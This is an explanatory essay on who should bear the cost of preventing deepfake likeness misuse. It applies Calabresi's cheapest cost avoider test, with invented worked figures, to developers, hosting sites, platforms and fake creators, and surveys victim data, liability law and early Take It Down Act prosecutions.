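# Who should bear the cost of preventing likeness misuse by generative models

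## Likeness misuse and the parties who could prevent it

A generative model is a program trained on very large collections of existing examples to produce new images, video, sound or text. Given a photograph or recording of a real person, many of these models can put the person's face on another body, make them appear naked, or read out any script in a voice their family would recognise.

A person's likeness is their recognisable face, body or voice. Likeness misuse means making or spreading a synthetic likeness of a real person without consent, in a way that harms that person or deceives others. Making an actor look thirty years younger in a film is not misuse if the actor agrees, even if the technology is the same. Synthetic likenesses are popularly called "deepfakes". *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the word to a Reddit user who opened a forum in November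 2017 for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos.

### Three forms of harm

Researchers have studied sexual images more than any other form of likeness misuse. A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Nudification tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image, have made synthetic ones easy to produce. These images harm the person depicted even when viewers know they are fake, as visitors to a site that advertises deepfakes do. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) describes lasting anxiety and distress among victims, and in some cases suicidal thoughts.

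The best recent figures concern children. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates, from children's own reports, that someone turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes in the year before the survey. UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, then scaled up the results using population and internet-use data, so the total is a projection. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. Children who never learned of a fake could not report it, which lowers the estimate.

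Fraud by impersonation has two victims, the person copied and the person deceived. Ajder and colleagues describe a case in which the head of a British firm wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary after a phone call from a man he believed was the chief executive of the firm's German parent company. Euler Hermes, the firm's insurer, attributed the call to a synthetic voice, though nobody had released a recording to confirm this. The firm lost the money, and Euler Hermes reimbursed it. The German executive lost no money, but the caller had imitated his voice to defraud a colleague, and any claim he might bring would have little to do with the $243,000.

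The FBI's report on US internet crime in 2025 has a section on AI for the first time, covering 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). Investment scams account for $632 million of that (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), and older adults lost $352 million, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The bureau received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of $20.877 billion (PPC Land, *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*). AI-related complaints therefore made up about 2 per cent of the total and accounted for about 4 per cent of the losses.

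The $893 million figure both overcounts and undercounts likeness misuse. It includes fake social media profiles and forged identity documents, which need not copy any real person, but omits people who never realised that the voice or face was synthetic. The FBI itself thinks its AI figures may be too low.

Unlicensed replicas are used to sell things or entertain. An advertiser might clone an actor's voice instead of hiring the actor. The person copied loses a fee and control over what their face or voice endorses, and customers may trust an endorsement that nobody gave. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Is This Real?*, warns companies that they can misuse a person's likeness in their own marketing, digital avatars, voice agents and entertainment content. Neither UNICEF's surveys nor the FBI's complaint data measure this kind of misuse, so its extent is much harder to state.

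These forms of misuse overlap. A video in which a famous investor appears to recommend a worthless cryptocurrency is both an unlicensed replica and a tool for fraud, and a blackmailer can use a sexual fake to extort money. Political fakes are somewhat different because a separate and growing body of election law governs them.

### Where "96 per cent" and "98 per cent" come from

The statistic that 96 or 98 per cent of all deepfakes are pornographic, which campaigners, legislators and scholars often cite, is narrower than it sounds. It does not show that a policy on likeness misuse today could more or less ignore fraud and replicas.

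The lower figure comes from Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that provided deepfake detection. In June and July 2019 they counted 14,678 deepfake videos. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of these and mainstream pornography sites another 802, which leaves 622 of any other kind. The method partly explains the high share of pornography. They found the dedicated sites by searching Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website", and they searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube they concentrated on channels that published only or mostly deepfakes, because a keyword search mostly returned videos about the subject. The count covered only video and did not include social networks such as Facebook or Instagram. Ajder acknowledged shortcomings in the data at the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake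 Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

The 98 per cent figure comes from a 2023 study by a different company, Security Hero, then operating as homesecurityheroes.com, which looked at 95,820 videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites (Euronews, 2023). Three members of the Northern Ireland Assembly each quoted one of the two percentages in a debate in January 2026. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* (2026) traced both to their origins and found the two methods similar. Two of those members also cited 550 per cent growth in deepfakes, which is just the increase from Deeptrace's total to Security Hero's.

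A few large sites can greatly affect figures like these. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) reports that MrDeepFakes alone hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos in November 2023, nearly half as many as Security Hero found in total. Careful authors still repeat such figures. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues give 98 per cent in their abstract and 96 per cent in their introduction, and they date the same 464 per cent rise in pornographic deepfakes from 2019 in one place and from 2022 in the other.

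What the two counts do support is a claim about videos on openly searchable sites in 2019 and 2023: nearly all were pornographic, and nearly all of the pornographic ones showed women. They say little about the sexual share of likeness misuse in 2026, which includes still images from nudification tools and cloned voices on the telephone. The finding about women has support from a quite different kind of evidence. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined 2,000 downloadable models that people had built to depict particular individuals, and 96 per cent of them depicted women. (This 96 per cent has no connection with Deeptrace's.)

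### One fake, from base model to discovery

Suppose a man wants a sexual image of a former colleague. Several companies may be involved in what happens next, and they differ a good deal in what they can see.

The first party is the developer, the company that trains a generative model and decides how to release it. It has never heard of either person. It trains a base model on enormous sets of captioned pictures, some with billions of pairs, until the model can turn a written description into a matching picture. The developer knows what went into the training data and can test what the model will draw, but it cannot identify a victim because there isn't one yet.

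How much a developer can do to prevent misuse depends largely on how the model is released. A hosted model runs only on its operator's servers, and users reach it through a website or an app. The operator can therefore read each request, look at any photo the user uploads, check the picture before delivering it, and close the user's account. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say that users can sometimes get round these checks quite easily.

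Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model on their own machine. The developer then can't see what users request or what images the model produces, and a filter works only as long as the user keeps it. Hawkins and colleagues name Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, as the leading open-weight image generators.

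The developer cannot take the model back either. In June 2019, the website of an early nudification app called DeepNude went offline within a week of launch, after a critical article sent many visitors to it. The app's makers promised to release no further versions, but other people kept repackaging and distributing the software, and two new services soon offered what they called an improved version, at prices from a dollar a photo.

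The base model has probably never learned the colleague's face. Someone can teach it the face by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, such as photos or recordings of one person. Changing the whole model takes a lot of computing power, so most people who do this make an adapter instead. An adapter, often called a LoRA after the technique of low-rank adaptation, is a small add-on file that gives a base model a new ability, such as drawing one particular person, without changing the model's own parameters.

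If the man trains an adapter at home, nobody else sees it happen. If he uses a commercial fine-tuning service, or a voice-cloning service to make a fake recording, the company receives a batch of files that all show or record the same real person. That may be the clearest warning sign in the chain, but the company can't tell from the files whether the customer is that person or has her permission.

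Someone who wants to misuse a person's likeness may not need to train a model. Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai let users upload and download models and adapters, and Hawkins and colleagues found tens of thousands of variants there that depict real people, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. A site has no record of what people generate at home with a downloaded file, but it does have the file's name, tags and description. Hawkins and colleagues used only that information in their study, and many of the descriptions openly indicated sexual use. A site could run the same search on its own records.

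If the man generates the image on a home computer, only he sees it happen. Many fakes need no fine-tuning or adapter before this step, because an image-editing model or a nudification tool can work from an existing photo. The operator of an online nudification tool receives the clothed picture and returns the nude one, so it can see exactly what the tool is being used for, and it earns its money from that use.

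Next he posts the image. A posting platform is a social network, video site, search engine or similar service through which fakes reach an audience. The platform can see the file, the account that posted it and how fast it spreads, but not how the man made it, and usually not whether the woman agreed. Once the platform knows about one image, it can look for copies by hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files. Some operators don't want to look, because their sites exist to host fakes. Visitors to one such site, MrDeepFakes, had watched its videos more than 1.5 billion times by November 2023.

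One company can hold several of these positions. With Grok's image editing on the social network X, the same business developed the model, ran it and distributed the results. UNICEF warns that the risks can grow when generative tools are built into the platforms where images spread. By contrast, a fraudster can use a cloned voice in a telephone call without posting it anywhere, so posting platforms cannot help prevent that kind of fraud.

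Only the woman depicted knows for certain that she did not consent, but she is usually the last to learn of the image, and if she finds out at all, it is already circulating. Few victims then start any official process. *1 in 5 Children Across 21 Countries Have Experienced Tech-Facilitated Sexual Exploitation* (allAfrica, 2026) reports on UNICEF's wider survey, which covers children and every kind of technology-enabled sexual abuse, not only AI fakes. In more than 40 per cent of cases nobody else found out, and fewer than 1 per cent reached the police, social workers or helplines. Victims most often stayed silent because they did not know where to go or whom to tell.

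The victim of a fraud tends to be the one who discovers it, often after the money has gone. Knowing about the technology may not help much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that manipulative AI content deceives people who know about AI as readily as it deceives others.

### Who bears the loss now

The companies that could act early to stop a fake don't know who it will hurt. The victim knows, but can act only late. If nobody stops the fake, the victim bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else. Two pieces of American law strongly affect whether that can happen.

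Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. If the man uploads his fake to a social network, the woman may be able to sue him, but she usually cannot make the network pay. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that the statute does not protect a company whose own model generated the picture, but this is disputed.

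The right of publicity protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. It suits the case of the actor whose voice an advertiser has cloned, but it fits the former colleague's case poorly because a man who shares a fake for free isn't obviously using it commercially. Wiley reports that more and more states are filling such gaps with civil and criminal laws on AI replicas.

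The man who made the image is the most blameworthy of them all, but victims often cannot identify the maker. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues add that makers typically cannot pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter them. They would place responsibility on developers instead, as the companies best placed to build in safeguards. That is plausible for a hosted model, but less clearly right for an open-weight model that someone else fine-tunes long after its release. In that case, a fine-tuning service, a model-hosting site or a posting platform may have information that the developer never had. Precautions cost money and some fakes will get past all of them, which leaves the question of who should pay for prevention and for the harm it misses.

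## The cheapest cost avoider test

Economists who study accidents generally hold that the cheapest cost avoider should pay for them, meaning the party that could reduce the combined cost of harm and prevention most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, introduced the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), thinking mainly of car crashes. American courts dealt with each crash by asking whose fault it was, but Calabresi considered what society should do about crashes in general and concluded that looking for fault was a poor way to reduce them.

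### Calabresi's argument

*The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005) summarises Calabresi's three kinds of accident cost. Primary costs are the injuries and losses from accidents and the money spent on preventing them. Secondary costs depend on who bears a loss. A $50,000 bill can ruin one person but would come to five cents each if a million people split it. Tertiary costs are those of running the system, including its courts, lawyers, insurers and regulators. Cutting one kind of cost can raise another. For example, a fund that paid every victim in full would spread losses well but give people little reason to prevent them.

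Calabresi took it as an axiom that accident law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them, though only by fair means. Having as few accidents as possible can't be the only aim, because prevention has costs too. A country could end road deaths by banning cars, and it could get rid of most synthetic nudes by banning software that edits photographs of people, but few people would accept either ban.

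Let *x* be spending on precautions, *h* the harm from an incident, and *p*(*x*) the probability of an incident, which falls as spending rises. The sum to minimise is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. It is lowest when one more dollar of precaution would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. Beyond that point, further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevented.

The last step is to decide who should be liable. A company that must pay for any harm that occurs has a reason to spend on prevention as long as that costs less than the harm. If the law makes someone pay who can do little about the harm, the harm continues. So liability should go to whoever can most reduce the combined cost of harm and prevention.

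Richard Posner, also a federal judge and a founder of the economic study of law, disputes much of this in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005). He objects that most secondary costs are not really costs, since a payment from an insurer to a victim only transfers money. He still considers the search for the cheapest cost avoider a useful way to start thinking about a legal rule.

### Who can weigh the costs and act on them

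The economist Ronald Coase argued in a 1960 article, "The Problem of Social Cost", that if everyone could bargain for free, safety would not depend on who the law made bear the loss. Suppose one party could prevent a $100 accident for $5, while the victim would have to spend $50 to prevent it. If the first party is liable, it spends the $5. If it isn't, the victim can offer it $10 or $20 to take the precaution, and both are better off. According to Medema (2014), some 6,000 articles discuss or invoke this result, known as the Coase theorem, and it remains one of the most disputed ideas in law and economics.

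Strangers can rarely bargain like this. A woman doesn't know that someone will turn her photograph into a sexual fake next year, or which company's model he will use. Courts and lawmakers therefore have to guess what a bargain would have produced. Calabresi defined the cheapest cost avoider in much the same terms, as the party it would be most worthwhile to pay to change its behaviour.

Negligence law treats costs differently, making people pay only for harm they cause by being careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke away from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand wrote the duty of care as an inequality. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident without it (*P*) times the loss if the accident happens (*L*). A judge or jury has to make this comparison for one party's conduct at a time.

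The $5 and $50 figures come from a critique of Hand's formula by Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of their "Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts". They consider a traditional rule that a careless victim recovers nothing. Under this rule, the party with the $5 precaution has no reason to take it, because the victim would be careless not to spend $50 to avoid a $100 loss. The victim therefore spends the $50, and prevention costs $45 more than necessary.

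Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide which party was in the best position to judge whether a precaution was worth taking and to act on that judgment. The court would then hold that party strictly liable, which means liable whether or not it had been careless. It would leave the choice of precautions to that party.

One party may be better at weighing the costs while another can act more easily. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought a court would then have to compare the two advantages. The problem is acute in likeness misuse, since the victim knows she did not consent while the developer controls the model.

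### The scale of an activity, and gatekeepers

A company chooses both its precautions and how much of a risky activity to engage in, including how many users to admit, which features to offer, and whether to release a model at all. The economist Steven Shavell separated these choices in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care owes nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it expands until more activity no longer benefits it. Society would be better off if the company stopped earlier, at the point where the benefit of a little more activity equals the extra harm it is likely to cause. Strict liability gives the company a reason to stop there because it must pay for that harm.

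Suppose an image service earns $12 million a year from a feature for editing photographs of real people and, even with a good filter, the feature leads to fakes that do $20 million of harm a year (both figures are invented). Under negligence, the service keeps the feature because its filter meets the standard of care. Under strict liability, it would lose $8 million a year on the feature, so it would redesign or withdraw it. That could be a mistake if users value the feature at much more than they pay for it. Strict liability can also lead people who expect full compensation to take less care, but this matters less here because most victims of likeness misuse were exposed only because someone could record their face or voice, not because they were careless.

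Both rules rely on the party facing liability to respond to it. Many people who make fakes do not, because they are anonymous or cannot pay damages. In the 1980s, the corporate law scholar Reinier Kraakman studied what the law can do in this situation. He described gatekeepers, private parties who can block misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve false accounts.

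Kraakman thought it sensible to hold gatekeepers liable when ordinary penalties fail to deter wrongdoers, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to refuse them, they cannot easily switch to a less scrupulous gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. The third condition is the doubtful one for likeness misuse. If a hosted model refuses to undress the person in a photograph, an open-weight model may do it instead. A large social network is harder to replace for someone who wants a large audience, but not for someone who only wants to send a fake to a few classmates.

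### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that without prevention there would be 1,000 incidents of likeness misuse a year, each causing $50,000 of harm, for a total of $50 million. A developer could stop 60 per cent of incidents with a filter that costs $5 million a year. A posting platform could stop 30 per cent by screening uploads, at a cost of $4 million a year. Two million potential victims could stop 20 per cent by each spending $60 a year on monitoring.

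| Precaution, used alone | Yearly cost | Incidents stopped | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filter | $5m | 600 | $30m | $25m |
| Platform screening | $4m | 300 | $15m | $11m |
| Monitoring by potential victims | $120m | 200 | $10m | −$110m |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, even though screening costs less than its filter. The filter cuts the total cost of harm and prevention from $50 million to $25 million, while screening cuts it only to $39 million. Monitoring by potential victims would raise the total to $160 million, because each would spend $60 to avoid $5 of expected harm.

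Hand's formula is less decisive, because a court looking at either the developer or the platform alone would find it negligent for doing nothing. The developer could avoid $30 million of harm for $5 million, and the platform could avoid $15 million for $4 million. If bargaining were free, as in Coase's hypothetical, the 2 million potential victims could buy the filter for $2.50 each and avoid $15 each in expected harm, but in practice nobody could organise the collection.

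Even if the developer is chosen, screening by the platform can still be worthwhile. With the filter running, 400 incidents remain. If screening stops 30 per cent of those, it prevents another 120, which avoids $6 million of harm for $4 million. The combined net benefit rises by $2 million to $27 million, and 280 incidents still get through. This assumes that the fakes that slip past the filter are as easy to spot as any others. They may well be harder to spot, and if screening caught fewer than 80 of the 400, it would cost more than it saved.

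Now suppose that the filter reaches only a fifth of incidents, because the people behind the rest run open-weight models on their own computers. It still stops 60 per cent of the 200 incidents it reaches, or 120. That prevents $6 million of harm at a cost of $5 million, a net benefit of $1 million. Screening still has a net benefit of $11 million, because the platform receives the upload whichever model produced it, so the platform is now the cheapest cost avoider.

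With screening in place, the filter would prevent only 84 more incidents, avoiding $4.2 million in harm, which is less than its $5 million cost. If the filter reaches less than about 53 per cent of incidents, the platform replaces the developer as the cheapest cost avoider. Anyone who names either one as the cheapest cost avoider is therefore making a factual claim about how people produce fakes, even if they have not checked it.

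The $5 million should also include the value of the lawful pictures that a filter refuses, in addition to engineers and computers. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that restrictions early in the chain tend to be blunter, because they apply before anyone knows how a particular person will use the system. A filter that stops a model from drawing naked bodies affects artists as well as abusers.

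### Blame, wealth and profit

Holding a party liable as the cheapest cost avoider does not imply that it did anything wrong. The developer comes first in the original example even though it meant no one harm. The person who makes a fake is the most blameworthy person involved, but he does not appear in the table because he can safely ignore a threat of damages, so the threat would not stop him.

Wealth has little bearing on primary costs either. A rich company that can't detect the fakes can't prevent the harm, even if it can pay for it. Wealth does matter for secondary costs, since a large firm can absorb or insure a loss that would ruin an individual. Profit from misuse is more relevant to primary costs. It doesn't make a company better at stopping misuse, but a company that earns more as misuse grows has a reason to let it grow, which is the problem of scale that Shavell identified.

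Arguments for platform liability often conflate a company's ability to prevent harm cheaply with its ability to pay for prevention. Writing in The Point in 2026, Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that Calabresi's principle should cover digital platforms. They focus on scam advertising that uses deepfakes of public figures, and their main example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta receives the complaints, can observe patterns of behaviour on a very large scale, and controls the system through which the scams spread, all of which are good reasons to think it could prevent harm cheaply. Schiffrin and Stiglitz also argue that the technology industry is no longer fragile and that even large spending on prevention would reduce platforms' profits only slightly. That shows that the companies could afford the precautions, but not that they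 could take them more cheaply than other parties.

Schiffrin and Stiglitz cite Reuters reporting that Meta serves more than 15 billion "high risk" advertisements a day and earns over $7 billion a year from them. That revenue doesn't measure what prevention would cost. Their point that Meta charges scam advertisers more than regular ones is more relevant, because a company can't charge suspicious advertisers more unless it already has some way to identify them. If it does, it has already paid part of the cost of screening.

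### Pricing an injury to dignity

The example valued every incident at $50,000. For a fraud, one could start from the amount stolen. A sexual deepfake may cost its victim no money, and many people would say the injury can't be measured in money.

Economists reply with a method they developed for valuing lives. If workers want $500 extra to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed, their choices imply a value of $5 million per life. Posner, who thought Calabresi too gloomy about this method, reports estimates for American lives of roughly $4 million to $9 million. But the method needs a market in which people trade the risk for money, as they do with dangerous jobs, and no comparable market exists for the risk of appearing in a sexual deepfake. The amount people would pay to avoid a risk also depends on their wealth, so the method can put a lower value on an injury to a poor person than on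 the same injury to a rich one.

How much this weakens the test depends on what one wants to decide. In the original example, the developer's filter beats platform screening whenever an incident does more than about $3,300 of harm, so even a very rough estimate of harm would be enough to decide who should act first. Whether the platform should then screen as well is harder to decide, because screening pays for itself only if an incident does more than about $33,300 of harm. In the version with open-weight models, adding a filter to screening is worthwhile only if an incident does more than about $59,500 of harm.

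A court or legislature could therefore decide who should act first without putting an exact monetary value on dignity. It could hardly avoid valuing dignity when deciding how much prevention to require, because any limit on precautions implies some value for the harm that still occurs.

In *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo makes a broader objection: there is no objective measure of social cost. Technology changes and nobody can foresee all the consequences, so in his view courts cannot reliably tell who the cheaper cost avoider is. He would drop the comparison and hold people strictly liable for the harm they cause. That works best when it is clear who caused the harm. If one company made the base model, a stranger made the adapter and a platform spread the result, a court would need some principle for choosing among these causes.

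Posner objects that Calabresi cited no data for his claim that workers' compensation had made an enormous difference to the number of workplace accidents. Later research left the effect unclear, and Posner says the scheme may even have raised injury rates by making workers less careful. It is just as easy to call a company the cheapest cost avoider because it is large and technically skilled, without finding out what its precautions cost or how many fakes they stop.

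### Harm that somebody intends

Calabresi wrote about accidents, which are usually unintended, but people who make sexual fakes or commit fraud with cloned voices act deliberately. They could also avoid the harm at no cost by not using the software. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that for intentional misuse, the cheapest cost avoider may be the user, who chooses whether to use AI to cause harm.

The maker of a fake gives up the pleasure or money he expected if he stops, but it would be odd to count that loss as a reason to let him continue. *The Domain of Torts* offers a principled reason to exclude it. On its account, courts weigh costs against benefits only when a risky activity benefits the public. Someone who seeks a purely private benefit and exposes others to a risk that they do not impose on him is liable, however large the benefit. The maker of a fake clearly seeks a private benefit.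 A general-purpose image model is harder to classify because it earns private profits and also has uses that the public values.

Intent also causes a practical difficulty. Unlike a driver stopped by a guard rail, a person refused by one service may try another, and the refusal prevents an incident only if he gives up. Suppose, in the original example, that half of the 600 incidents the filter stops happened anyway because the makers switched to other tools. The filter would then prevent 300 incidents and yield a net benefit of $10 million, compared with $11 million for platform screening. Screening would also prevent fewer incidents if people moved to other sites. The comparison should therefore use the success rates that remain after wrongdoers adapt, which are much harder to measure than the share of requests a filter blocks.

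### When more than one party can act

Naming a single cheapest avoider can weaken everyone's incentive to take care. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision between two barges. If neither knows what precautions would cost the other, neither can predict which one a court will hold liable. Each also gains when the other takes care, because without an accident there is no lawsuit. Both therefore take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a tragedy of common safety, by analogy with overused common land.

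They propose a fine for failing to take a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. A party can't escape the fine by relying on somebody else to be careful. They admit that they compare liability with an ideal regulator, and that real regulators can fall under the influence of the companies they oversee.

The argument applies only partly to generative models. It concerns cases in which only one of the two parties should take care. That is true of the open-weight version of the example but not of the original, where a filter and screening together did best. A developer and a large platform also have years to learn about each other's safeguards, while two barges have minutes. Even so, each can hope that the other's safeguards will stop the misuse.

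For outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, *Mapping AI Policy* raises the possibility of joint and several liability, under which a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. This would give every party a reason to prevent the harm, though the companies would still have to work out how to split the damages.

### Developers as landlords

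The fullest attempt to apply Calabresi's test to generative AI compares the companies that own large models to landlords. It focuses on cloned voices, where listeners have no visual flaws to warn them. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Training GPT-3 took 1,024 specialised chips and 34 days and cost more than $4.6 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra may have cost as much as $191 million. The owners mostly rent out access instead of selling copies. They, not their customers, choose the training data, control the parameters and set the safety rules. The owner should therefore be liable by default when the model does harm, just as a landlord must keep a building fit to live in.

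The owner could reduce its liability by restricting unidentified users to functions that it has tested thoroughly, although it might still owe civil damages for what they did. If it kept a record linking each registered user's requests to their outputs, liability would mostly pass to the user. For a request involving a celebrity, the owner would also have to notify the celebrity, keep the record for longer and warn the user. If the fake depicted a private individual, the user would become liable on distributing it, and the owner would have to prevent its reproduction once somebody reported the misuse. Supporters expect these measures to be cheap, because companies already keep such logs and promise to cover copyright claims against some customers.

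This is a reasonable case for hosted models, since the operator sees the request and can refuse it. The record-keeping is less convincing as prevention, because a log does not stop a fake, and passing liability to a user who cannot pay leaves the victim with the loss. Logs could still deter some people by making them easier to catch. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity.

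The tenancy comparison doesn't hold for open-weight models, because developers can't supervise users who have their own copies. The proposal exempts organisations that train models without making money from them, with Meta's release of its Llama models as an example. This exemption is generous, because a developer could escape liability by giving up the control that justified it. Shavell's distinction suggests looking at decisions made before release, since a developer that can't police a model afterwards can still decide what to remove from it beforehand, or whether to release it at all.

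Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also assign the cost to developers, but largely by elimination, because they consider makers judgment-proof and platforms protected by Section 230. This identifies someone a victim might be able to sue, but it does not show that developers can prevent harm more cheaply than platforms can, since Section 230 has no effect on what screening costs. If Congress repealed it, much of the argument from elimination would disappear, but the costs in the worked example would stay the same.

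The landlord proposal and Schiffrin and Stiglitz's article both rely on Calabresi, but the proposal identifies developers as the cheapest cost avoider and the article identifies platforms. Much of the disagreement comes from the type of misuse. An advertising platform deals directly with the scammer who buys an ad, but it has no access to a private telephone call that uses a cloned voice. *Mapping AI Policy* concedes that reasonable people will disagree about who could prevent a given harm most cheaply, and treats the principle as a starting point.

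### The reply from fairness and rights

Some legal theorists reject the test even when the costs are calculated correctly. Coleman, a philosopher of law, worked within Calabresi's framework for years and later came to see that as a mistake. Courts in private lawsuits used to ask whether the defendant had wronged the plaintiff and so owed her repair. Coleman objects that Calabresi replaced this with a policy question about how to manage the total cost of accidents, in which the plaintiff's injury is one item. He now thinks that duties and wrongs come before the size and distribution of losses.

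Coleman also asks why victims should bear the harm that is not worth preventing. In the worked example, 280 people a year are still harmed after the filter and the screening are in place. Under a negligence rule, they would get nothing from the developer or the platform, since both took every justified precaution. They would bear $14 million of losses for a policy that benefits everybody else. Calabresi's own answer was to spread such losses, for example through insurance. Strict liability of the kind he proposed with Hirschoff would go further by making the cheapest cost avoider pay for the remaining harm as well. Coleman's deeper objection would still apply, because the victim would receive money only on the grounds that the developer was an efficient place to put the loss, and nobody would have to acknowledge having wronged her.

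*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) proposes a test of fairness that compares the risks the two sides impose on each other, without adding up costs, and allows for excuses. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so neither has much reason to complain about the ordinary risks of driving. A woman with a photograph on a social network poses no similar danger to the man who downloads it or to the company whose model makes a fake nude from it. On this view she has a strong claim even if preventing the fake would have cost more than $50,000.

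*Accidents of the Great Society* (2005) describes Calabresi's aim as reducing costs within limits set by justice, though Coleman complains that Calabresi never made those limits clear. Those limits matter most for the people depicted. If monitoring one's own likeness became cheap enough, a pure cost comparison could make potential victims the cheapest avoiders, and a woman who had not paid for monitoring would have to bear the loss from a stranger's deliberate abuse. Fletcher and Coleman can explain why that would be wrong regardless of what monitoring costs.

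A theory based on wrongs most directly supports holding the man who made the fake responsible. It gives less help in choosing between a developer, a hosting site and a platform, none of which set out to harm the woman depicted.

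## Making the creator of the fake pay

The case for making developers, hosting sites and platforms pay for prevention depends on how far the threat of damages or prison fails to stop people from making harmful fakes.

### Finding the creator and collecting from him

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) gives the standard account of why lawsuits against creators fail. A file's metadata may not reveal who generated it, and whoever posts it can use Tor, a network that conceals users' internet addresses. Even an identified creator may live in a country where an American court order has no practical effect. Suing is expensive, and winning is worth little if the creator can't pay damages. A lawsuit may also lead more people to look for the fake, unless the court lets the victim use a pseudonym.

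The law is a smaller obstacle. A victim can sue for defamation, for "false light" (recklessly creating a harmful false impression of her), or for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires "extreme and outrageous conduct". Chesney and Citron think a humiliating sexual fake would probably qualify as such conduct. Copyright might help if she took the original photo, although the creator could argue fair use. A victim who can identify a solvent creator in her own country therefore has decent claims, but few victims can.

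Criminal law removes one of these difficulties, because people who own nothing can still be sent to prison. Police can also trace accounts and seek extradition. Chesney and Citron still expected prosecution to help "only to a limited extent", because local police often lacked the training to pursue online abuse, federal specialists were better but few, and only the most extreme cases were likely to get attention. They wrote this six years before Congress made it a federal crime to publish a sexual deepfake.

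### The first federal prosecutions

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove reported images and makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. The maximum sentence is two years for a forgery of an adult and three for a forgery of a minor. Someone who makes a sexual fake but never shares it does not commit this offence.

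Peter Beck, a reporter for the legal newsletter Court Watch, counted three defendants by July 2026. The first was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated images. He also sent the fakes to one former girlfriend's mother while posing as a sympathetic friend to the daughter. Local police questioned him two days after the woman came to them, and he admitted sending the messages. They arrested him and he was ordered not to contact her, but the messages started again three months later.

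According to the Justice Department, Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, so any one company's refusal would hardly have stopped him. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. Publishing digital forgeries, the new offence, can explain at most three of those years, since Beck lists only one count of it, so the long sentence mostly reflects crimes that were already illegal before the Act.

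The other two defendants, whom federal prosecutors in New York charged in May 2026, published on a much larger scale. Prosecutors say that one, a 51-year-old man, had a page of fake celebrity pornography that received at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by comparing his profile picture with driving-licence records. Prosecutors accuse the other, a 20-year-old, of publishing about 113 albums depicting at least 50 women, including images made from graduation pictures in a school yearbook.

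Three defendants in 14 months is a small number for a country the size of the United States, though the law is new and investigations take time. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn these cases are getting harder to prosecute. Beck thinks the Act works well against prolific or persistent offenders, but doubts it can do much about an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images.

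Borders have proved less of a barrier than Chesney and Citron feared, at least for large targets. In June 2026, after a tip from Italy, American authorities seized two sites that published sexual fakes of famous women, and French authorities arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them. In a later operation, the FBI and French authorities seized two more sites and arrested a suspected administrator aged 25 (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). Manhattan's district attorney took down 12 sites with sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). But seizing a site doesn't necessarily identify the people who made the images, and it doesn't stop someone from sending a fake directly to the victim's family.

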